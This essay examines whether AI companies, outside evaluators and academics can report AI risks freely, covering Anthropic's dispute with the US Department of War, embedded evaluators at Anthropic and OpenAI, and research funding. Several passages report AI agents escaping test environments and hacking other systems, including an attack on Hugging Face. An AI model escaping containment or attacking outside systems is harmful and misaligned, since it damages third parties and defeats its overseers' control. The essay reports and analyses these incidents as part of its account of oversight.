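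A better example is Anthropic's August risk report, which disclosed that the company's filters against misuse for chemical and biological weapons had a gap that no one there noticed for eleven months (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Outsiders would probably never have learned of the gap otherwise. Anthropic also raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind, writing in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had revealed alarming things it didn't have to disclose.

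He added the condition that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it". Publishing moderately bad news earns trust, and a company could use that trust to hide something worse. Nobody has evidence that Anthropic did this. An outsider can test for it only by seeing the private version, as METR did. METR complained about the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two", which is small compared with the gap between what the tobacco companies knew about nicotine and what they told Congress.

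### Where the tobacco and oil comparison fails

The heads of the three leading AI companies signed a public statement that their product might cause human extinction. People who distrust these companies often compare them with tobacco and oil companies, but the heads of seven tobacco companies swore that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Critics can accuse AI companies of recklessness, or of claiming too easily that the technology is safest in their hands, but can hardly accuse them of hiding that it might be dangerous.

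The largest risks also have no agreed measurement. Exxon's scientists predicted warming in degrees per decade, and temperature records later showed that most of their projections were accurate. No such measurement can check Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25%, because humanity's survival would be consistent with a risk of 25% or of zero. Even for the speed of Anthropic's own research, which the company can observe directly, estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. When experts disagree this much in private, a cautious public statement may be an honest report of confusion. This disagreement also means a company could greatly overstate or understate its estimate without anyone being able to prove it.

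AI companies also have a better reason for secrecy than tobacco companies did. Publishing a working way around a model's safeguards helps people who want to misuse it, whereas publishing how toxic cigarette smoke is doesn't help anyone make a deadlier cigarette. That justifies hiding the method but not the weakness, and Anthropic did disclose the gap in its filters.

The comparison works better for products already on sale. There the harm is measurable, and the company holds most of the data.

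### Present harms and distant ones

Warning about extinction carries little legal risk for a company, because no customer can sue over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. But an admission that its chatbot is hurting users could soon be used as evidence in a lawsuit. A company that wanted to protect its sales would therefore be more candid about distant dangers than present ones.

Some evidence suggests that AI companies understate risk. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI companies and six universities. The companies' research concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release. Only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, misinformation, and medical or financial advice. Strauss and colleagues argue that the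 people best placed to see such harms have financial reasons to play them down.

But the university figure was only 6%, and professors don't lose sales when they publish bad news, so something besides commercial pressure must explain most of the neglect. One possible explanation is that outside researchers lack data, since only the companies can see how millions of people use their products. If so, the companies may be limiting what the public learns by not sharing that data, even if they never suppress a paper.

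OpenAI has released some unflattering numbers. In October 2025 it estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations in a given week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company published the estimate two months after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued it, so the lawsuit may be part of the reason it did so.

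*WIRED* reported in December 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should not avoid hard subjects, but that it should also build solutions because it was putting AI into the world. A spokesperson said the team did rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits.

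Kwon's answer doesn't rule out the accusation, since a company that prefers to wait for a solution will publish bad news later or not at all. The unpublished drafts would show who was right. OpenAI had released one potentially alarming study that September, in which the best AI models matched or beat experienced professionals on nearly half of a set of work tasks. That result might worry workers, but it might also attract business customers.

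Anthropic drew the opposite complaint about jobs, that it overstated the risk. In May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If that proves too high, he will have overstated the danger, but he will have distorted it only if he didn't believe his prediction. The two companies sell similar products to similar customers, so the opposite complaints suggest that commercial pressure alone doesn't determine what a company says.

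Companies seem more likely to understate than overstate harm to current users, because they hold the data and could be held legally liable. Anthropic leaned slightly towards understating the speed of AI research in August 2026 and corrected itself by November. Statements about extinction are the hardest to judge. Company leaders stress this risk more than most researchers do, and some have profited from the attention. But Jacob Coxon's warning was more alarming than Anthropic's official statements, and Evan Hubinger, a member of Anthropic's safety staff, agreed with it. If companies were inventing the danger to sell their products, their safety staff would probably sound calmer than their executives.

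## Have governments punished AI companies for what they say about risk?

Governments can punish companies for warnings, especially companies that sell to them. Argentina fined consultancies for their inflation estimates. Standard & Poor's claimed that a US lawsuit was revenge for downgrading the country's credit rating, but never proved it. The closest case involving AI began when Anthropic told the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, that its models were not safe for two military uses. The government then barred Anthropic from federal work. Two courts have disagreed about whether the government did this because of what the company said.

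### From a contract to a ban

American defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines attack without a person deciding to. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told the company that autumn to accept a new term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

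From December, Dario Amodei exchanged polite and detailed emails about the term with Emil Michael, an under secretary of war. Both sides also stated their positions publicly. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. That month, Amodei published an essay calling for strict limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

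On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the term. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk to national security, which can exclude a company from government work. He also suggested he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

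Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next afternoon President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told everyone who did business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Within days the Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were ending their use of Claude.

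On March 2, after Hegseth had announced the designation, Michael wrote a four-page memo justifying it. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### What the two sides wanted

Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons mainly because it believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found these limits unacceptable.

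The department argued that it should have the final say. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. Commanders already have to obey the law, and they may find it hard to plan around a supplier's extra conditions. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits.

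He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that news stories in the court record identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the sanctions, Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

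Thayer (2026) defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a supplier creates uncertainty in operations if it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, did not choose between these positions. In her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (March 26, 2026), she noted that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed that the department could stop using Claude. The lawsuit was about the penalties that went beyond that.

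### The test for retaliation

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to punish people or companies for protected speech. In Lin's court, a company that alleges retaliation has to show three things:

- it engaged in protected speech
- the government's action would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing to speak
- the speech was a substantial motive for the action

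If the company succeeds, the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it could have.

Lin blocked the sanctions in March and ruled for Anthropic on its free speech claim on August 27. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected the same claim in a parallel case by two votes to one. In the majority opinion, whose reasoning Reason reproduces, Judge Gregory Katsas agreed with Lin that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion was harmful, but disagreed about what caused the exclusion.

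### Speaking, refusing, or both

Anthropic refused a contract term and publicly criticised the department's demand. Either or both might have provoked the government. A company could do both, either one alone, or neither, and the evidence for these four cases is uneven.

| What the company did | Evidence | How the government responded |
|---|---|---|
| Spoke publicly about AI safety without having refused the term | Anthropic in 2024 and most of 2025 | It awarded a contract worth up to $200 million |
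| Resisted the term without a public dispute | The private talks of late 2025 | It kept negotiating |
| Refused the term and criticised the demand publicly | Anthropic's statement of February 26, 2026 | It announced sanctions the next day |
| Neither refused nor criticised | Other suppliers, according to Hegseth | It gave no other American company this designation |

Katsas compared Anthropic's early years with February 2026. The company had advocated AI safety since its founding, and the department had rewarded it with a contract. The department kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the term, so Katsas concluded that the refusal caused the department to act.

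Lin compared the department's conduct during the private talks with its conduct in February 2026. Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, and in that time the department had given the company a high security clearance and praised its work. The record contained no mention of a supply-chain risk from before newspapers reported the dispute. Lin therefore concluded that the department had changed its treatment of Anthropic because of the public criticism.

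Both comparisons are limited because Anthropic's speech and its negotiating position changed at the same time. Katsas treated the speech as constant, but a general essay about AI weapons is milder than a public rejection of the department's demand two days after an ultimatum. Lin treated the refusal as constant, but Anthropic was still bargaining in December, and its refusal in February was final. Amodei also delivered the final refusal and the criticism in one statement, so their timing cannot show which one the government was responding to.

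It would be most useful to know what the department would have done if Amodei had given his final refusal in a private email and said nothing to the press. Hegseth's ultimatum suggests that he would have imposed the designation anyway, because it required Anthropic to accept the term, not to keep quiet.

Michael's memo suggests that the criticism mattered too. He gave four reasons why the risk had grown: Anthropic had insisted on restrictive terms, claimed an approval role in operations, behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and questioned Claude's use during active operations. At least two of these are complaints about what Anthropic's leaders said.

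Another of Lin's arguments seems weaker. The government's lawyers wrote that the department feared hidden changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the term on February 27 would not have saved Anthropic. But the lawyers made that argument months later, and Hegseth's ultimatum implied that accepting the term would have been enough.

When the evidence for two causes is this hard to separate, the result can depend on who has to prove what. In Lin's court, once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. As Katsas stated the test, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion.

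The two judges were also reviewing different penalties. Katsas had to explain only why the department removed Claude from its own supply chain, and a refused contract term explains that fairly well. Lin also had to explain why the president banned Anthropic from agencies with no military role, and why Hegseth told contractors to cut commercial ties unrelated to defence. She pointed out in March that, under that rule, a defence contractor could not have used Claude for its customer service chatbot. It is hard to see how a disagreement about autonomous weapons required this. Lin thought the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

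Hegseth may instead have been trying mainly to get better terms. He threatened the penalty in advance, and his deputy was still negotiating the day after it took effect. Those facts fit hard bargaining at least as well as fear of sabotage. Hard bargaining would also explain why Hegseth threatened both to ban Anthropic and to declare it indispensable.

Anthropic's refusal was probably enough to lose it the department's business, and its public criticism probably made the punishment broader and harsher. The legal distinction between the two matters less to a company deciding what to say about its own product, because Anthropic's reason for refusing was a judgement about risk. Even if Katsas was entirely right about the cause, a supplier that expects this kind of penalty has a motive to call a use safe when its engineers think otherwise.

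### Why one designation still stands

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge each designation in a different court. The 2010 law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that an American company that openly insists on usage limits does not fit that description. The 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit's case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Katsas held that this law requires no bad motive, and wrote that he had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions".

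The government first claimed, in a March 17 declaration by Michael, that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. Michael had dropped that claim a week later. Anthropic had shown, with uncontradicted evidence, that it cannot access or change a model once the department is running it. The government then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Katsas accepted that this was a real risk, because Anthropic shapes each new model through training and the department cannot use old ones indefinitely.

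At the hearing in May he had also worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted. "You still have this concern that the model is still unpredictable," he said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Every large AI model is unpredictable, however, and the government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors'.

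The courts could disagree about whether Hegseth had the power to act because the two laws differ. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. But the First Amendment applies under both laws, so the difference between them does not explain why the courts disagreed about Hegseth's motive.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented without deciding the free speech question. She thought the 2018 law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms, so Hegseth had no authority to use it whatever his motive. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". So one judge has found that the government punished Anthropic for its speech, two have found that it did not, and Henderson would have ruled for the company on other grounds.

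On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Those cases show that the court is willing to do this, but not how often it turns such requests down. Until the court decides, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force, although Lin has set aside the other designation.

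### Did anyone else fall silent?

Lin devoted part of her August order to the chilling effect on others, and the evidence she collected is of several kinds.

Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies said in a court brief that the sanctions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand AI and how it could be misused. They know their field and their prediction is plausible, but they did not count any statements that people had withheld. They also spoke up themselves, in support of a company that competes with some of their employers.

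Trade associations for government contractors reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said their members feared similar treatment without warning. The lost contracts are verifiable, but they show that companies avoided Anthropic, not that companies stopped talking about risk.

The evidence about Anthropic's customers is more specific:

- More than a hundred business customers contacted the company about the sanctions, many of them worried about being associated with it.
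- One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration.
- Anthropic predicted that, if the sanctions stood, it would lose 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars in 2026.

The first two report events that the government did not dispute. The third is a forecast by a company that was asking a judge for help. All three describe the size of the penalty, which affects how frightened other companies should be, but none of them measures how much anyone has kept quiet.

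Lin did not need such a measurement, because the legal test is whether the action would deter an ordinary person, not whether it actually deterred anyone. The government did not contest that part of Anthropic's case. Lin's finding that the sanctions could chill speech is therefore much better supported than any claim about how much speech they chilled.

The government replied that Anthropic "continues to speak freely" and that its value had risen. Lin answered that her injunction had suspended the sanctions since March, so Anthropic's behaviour after that could not show what it would have done under them. This answer is fair but partial, because her injunction did not suspend the designation under the 2018 law. Anthropic kept warning about AI while that designation was in force, including in its October filing to investors.

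Anthropic is an unusual test, however, because it had already suffered consequences for speaking and had built its reputation on warnings. A better test would count what other companies published about military AI before and after February 27, and compare those that had defence contracts with those that did not. Neither court had such a count. Suppose, for example, that critical statements fell from 40 a year to 20 among defence contractors, and from 40 to 36 among the other companies. About 16 of the 20 missing statements would then need an explanation specific to defence contractors, such as fear of losing government work.

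### Export controls and GPT-5.6

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes both events.

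The timing looks suspicious in Anthropic's case. In June the company was suing the government in two courts and had already won an injunction in one. Officials had a motive to hurt it, and the Commerce Department gave them a second way to do so.

Most of the other evidence points away from retaliation. The government also restricted OpenAI, which had announced a deal with the Pentagon at about the time Hegseth banned Anthropic. The withdrawal lasted only 19 days. Anthropic was still pursuing its lawsuits when it restored the models, and it filed another brief against the department five days later. If officials had been punishing the company for its criticism, they would have had little reason to stop while the criticism continued.

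A general worry about powerful models explains both events better. A presidential order that June called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. Export controls are meant to keep sensitive technology out of foreign hands, so the government's decision to use them suggests it was concerned about what the models could do. Still, the government compelled Anthropic and only asked OpenAI. That might reflect hostility towards Anthropic or some difference between the models. Outsiders cannot easily tell, because in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing arrangements, The Information reported.

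Nothing in the public record connects the GPT-5.6 request to anything OpenAI had said. But a request can be hard to refuse when the government has recently banned a competitor for refusing one. If OpenAI agreed partly for that reason, the Anthropic case affected when OpenAI released the product. That isn't the same as affecting what OpenAI told the public about the product's dangers, but a company that has learned to avoid annoying officials may become careful about what it says as well as when it releases products.

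### When disclosure brings an investigation

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October the European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). In December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

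The disclosures probably helped to cause these inquiries, since regulators can't ask about incidents they don't know of, but that does not make the inquiries a reprisal. The Commission asked about containment, and it would have had the same reason to ask if a victim or a journalist had revealed the hacks. If the companies had instead published a frightening essay about what agents might do one day, there would have been no incident to investigate. And if regulators ignored every incident that companies reported, companies could escape responsibility by reporting their own incidents.

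Disclosure can be expensive even when the regulator's motives are good. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Suppose the Commission imposed that fine whenever it learned of a serious breach, and had a 10% chance of discovering one the company concealed. Concealing a breach would then cost the company €60 million on average, compared with €600 million for disclosing it. A company that cared only about fines would keep quiet unless the Commission cut the fine by at least 90% for companies that disclosed.

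The incentive to hide an incident is much weaker when someone else knows about it. If the victim had noticed the attack and the Commission had an 80% chance of hearing about it, concealment would cost €480 million on average, and a 20% discount would remove the advantage of hiding it. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was closer to this second case. An agent that broke out of its test environment but harmed nobody outside the company would be closer to the first case, and the public would be less likely to hear about it.

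The consequences for the two companies may be small. The Commission had not fined either of them by early December, and some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests like these. If the lawyers are right, the disclosures will have brought the companies some legal fees and awkward questions. Large fines, however, would give other companies a reason to describe their next incident more vaguely.

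## How free are outside evaluators and researchers to report AI risks?

People outside AI companies still have something to lose by publishing an unwelcome report, even though the companies can't fire them. An evaluator needs access to unreleased models, a professor may need data or a grant, and a campaign group needs money for lawyers if a company sues it. Government institutes that test AI take their instructions from politicians.

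### Evaluators inside the companies

Until 2026, evaluators mostly worked under contracts that let the company decide what they could publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts, which required evaluators to get written approval for anything they wanted to publish. The contracts treated results from unreleased models and the contract terms themselves as confidential, so evaluators couldn't freely tell readers how restricted they were. OpenAI said it reviewed reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it let METR, Apollo Research and others publish theirs.

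In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Dario Amodei promised to let embedded assessors into Anthropic, meaning outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that the company had started giving METR this access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: the evaluators Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models.

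| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff, which differ for each assessor |
| Duration | Ongoing | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Payment | None, but METR uses AI models free of charge | None for METR or Transluce, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Redactions | Anthropic can remove non-public information but can't veto a report | OpenAI can ask assessors to remove confidential information |
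| Delays | METR published its first assessment three weeks after the announcement | OpenAI can ask assessors to wait before publishing |
| Ending | Anthropic made the commitment voluntarily | The pilots expire unless OpenAI agrees to extend them |

Anthropic's terms are more generous, but "no veto" protects evaluators less than it suggests. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) told French readers in its headline that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators. Anthropic cannot suppress their conclusions, but it can redact their evidence, as it did heavily in METR's November assessment. METR could still tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing evidence. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

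OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of what Altman promised. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the evaluator Transluce called its access "not comparable" to an employee's. It can study a handful of models, including their written reasoning, and a selection of OpenAI's internal tests. OpenAI decides whether it gets more. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

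Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though it will have access to at least one. This is a serious gap because a model can do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company, will receive the unredacted findings, including problems that the public won't learn about.

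Apollo has six people at OpenAI, who can talk to staff under strict conditions. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors have to tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo also can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that someone had switched off a safety monitor for a week, but OpenAI wouldn't confirm this and Apollo couldn't find the logs, Apollo could report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

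The rule's purpose is reasonable, because hearsay from employees is a poor basis for a safety finding. But OpenAI will learn what its employees have been telling Apollo, and may work out who said it. Employees had a new reason to worry about being identified, because one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had been METR's contact at the company.

### Who pays the evaluators?

Anthropic bars its evaluators from owning its shares or depending on it financially. METR is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies, and refuses donations from employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. It does accept a large amount of free model use from AI companies, and would have to find other money for its research if they stopped providing it. OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to offer all its evaluators payment, which some declined, and never to make payment depend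 on the results.

Goodfire looks the least independent of the four. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement resembled contract work. He also cited a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A firm that might sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to soften its criticism of the company. But Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which a firm that cared only about money would probably not have done.

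Personal ties may matter as much as money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. The post quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. But few people understand the most advanced models without having worked near the companies that make them, and some join METR already critical of those companies. Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, complained when he left OpenAI that its economists were under pressure to act as advocates.

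### How a report can soften without a veto

Gyges objected that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote before Anthropic published its terms, but this objection still applies. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors if it dislikes what they write.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged, in an agreement with the White House, to work with outside evaluators, so ending all such work would be embarrassing. But either company could replace a blunt evaluator with a gentler one without breaking that pledge.

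The risk of losing access could lead even an evaluator who cares only about the public to keep softening its reports, and so to do less good than if it had been frank from the start. Suppose a frank report is worth 10 points to the public and a softened one is worth 8, and the company has a 60% chance of inviting the evaluator back next year after a frank report and a 90% chance after a softened one. An evaluator who plans to be frank next year expects 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16 points from being frank now and 8 + 0.9 × 10 = 17 from softening this year's report, so it softens. But next year it will have another year's access to protect, and if it softens again for the same reason, the expected total is only 8 + 0.9 × 8 = 15.2.

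METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, provides some direct evidence of pressure on outside evaluators. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had influenced how hard it resisted redactions and how it designed the exercise, including a "silent exit option" for companies that wanted to leave. Because of this option, readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew when it saw its results. METR also said that, apart from the exceptions it listed, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

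Companies can also influence a report just by commenting on a draft. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, they made minor changes to wording and method after hearing from the company. They disclosed this and said none of their conclusions had changed. Most such comments probably improve a report, so it is hard to notice the few that only make it more favorable to the company.

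So far, METR has not lost access because of its criticism. It found fault with several of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic then gave it more access. But METR also agreed each time that the risk it was reviewing was low. Nobody yet knows how a company would treat an evaluator that called the company's most profitable model too dangerous to sell.

The new right to describe restrictions should help. Transluce plans to report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's similar right an essential part of the deal.

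### Academics who need data and money

Professors have more job security than evaluators, but many study products whose data belongs to the manufacturer. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that technology companies can shape research on their products without faking anything. The article relies on examples, mostly from social media, and doesn't measure how often this happens.

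The companies' main power is their control over data. Researchers who also collect public posts on their own may withhold the results for fear that a company will cut off their access to its official data. X told some researchers to delete the data they had or pay $42,000 a month. When Meta worked with academics to study the 2020 US election, it chose the two lead academics, who already had ties to the company, and every experiment needed its approval. The project's independent observer called this "independence by permission".

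The academics in that project also didn't fully control what they were measuring. Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study, and the papers' reviewers didn't know about them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters on factory chimneys only while someone is measuring the pollution.

Their most precise example concerns statistical standards. One of the election studies found that votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who stopped using the platform. The p-value was 0.015, which means that chance alone would produce an effect at least this large 1.5% of the time. After a correction for testing many outcomes at once, the p-value rose to 0.076, above the usual limit of 0.05, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant. The correction was good practice, but Meta had used a looser limit of 0.10 in a study of how its platform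 benefits users' well-being, and the voting result would have met that limit.

Companies can also influence a field by choosing whom to fund. Suppose ten researchers disagree about whether a product is harmful, and the manufacturer gives grants to the three who doubt that it is. Even if all ten stay honest, those three can now publish more and train more students, and in ten years their view may look like the consensus. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". Donors who fear AI can skew the field the other way by funding the most alarmed researchers.

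Readers often can't tell which researchers have received company money. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people the company has funded, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. This suggests that many recipients didn't disclose their funding, but the number is unclear because each person may have written several relevant papers or none.

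In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers, most of them academics, and interviewed 17, to find out why the field does so few studies of how AI affects people. They did not ask about reprisals. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time as the biggest obstacle (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3). They rated harm to their careers at only 0.9.

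The question behind that low score was about studying people, so the score doesn't show that researchers feel free to criticise AI companies. But the interviews show how money can steer research without any threats. One researcher had to abandon a $300,000 study of people using AI, while another said a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000. Several interviewees also doubted that company research is neutral. One, from a nonprofit, worried that people trust the companies' evidence because it comes from such good scientists, even though the companies profit from making their models look robust.

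None of this evidence establishes that industry funding changes what academics conclude about AI. The closest measured link comes from research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman et al., 2026) reported that half the papers in top journals had ties to industry, most of them undisclosed, and that papers with ties tended to focus less on the effects of the platforms' own design. This is a correlation between funding and topic, and companies may prefer to fund people who already study other topics. A better test for AI would compare researchers who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one, and see whether their conclusions about risk diverged.

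### Subpoenas for critics

Some companies have taken critics to court. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it reported a rise in hate speech on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the lawsuit in March 2024, writing that the case was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech".

OpenAI's dispute with its critics is a less clear case. In 2025, Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional business, and several nonprofits were campaigning against the plan. That October, NBC News reported that OpenAI had used the lawsuit to subpoena documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it.

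Nathan Calvin, general counsel of a small group called Encode, wrote on X that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to his home as he and his wife sat down to dinner. It demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then campaigning for SB 53, the California AI safety law, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. By his account, insurers then refused to cover the group.

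Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the groups that opposed it. He called subpoenas a normal part of a lawsuit. Calvin and Johnston said Musk had not funded them.

Kwon's explanation would justify asking the groups whether Musk was paying them, but it doesn't explain well why OpenAI needed Calvin's messages about SB 53 or a list of journalists. Lawyers often ask for far more than they need, so the breadth of the demands doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to frighten anyone. The demands would still have frightened some people. A legislator's assistant or a former employee might hesitate to email a campaign group if OpenAI could end up reading the message. One of OpenAI's own staff, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", and added that he might be risking his career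 by writing it.

Encode and the Midas Project publicised the subpoenas and kept campaigning, but a group that quietly dropped the subject would probably have gone unnoticed.

Politicians who warn about AI may also face well-funded opponents. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores as its first target in November 2025. Bores, then running for Congress, had sponsored a New York bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. The fund was opposing his bill rather than a warning about AI, but other politicians could easily conclude that taking up the subject would draw similar opposition.

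### Two government institutes change their names

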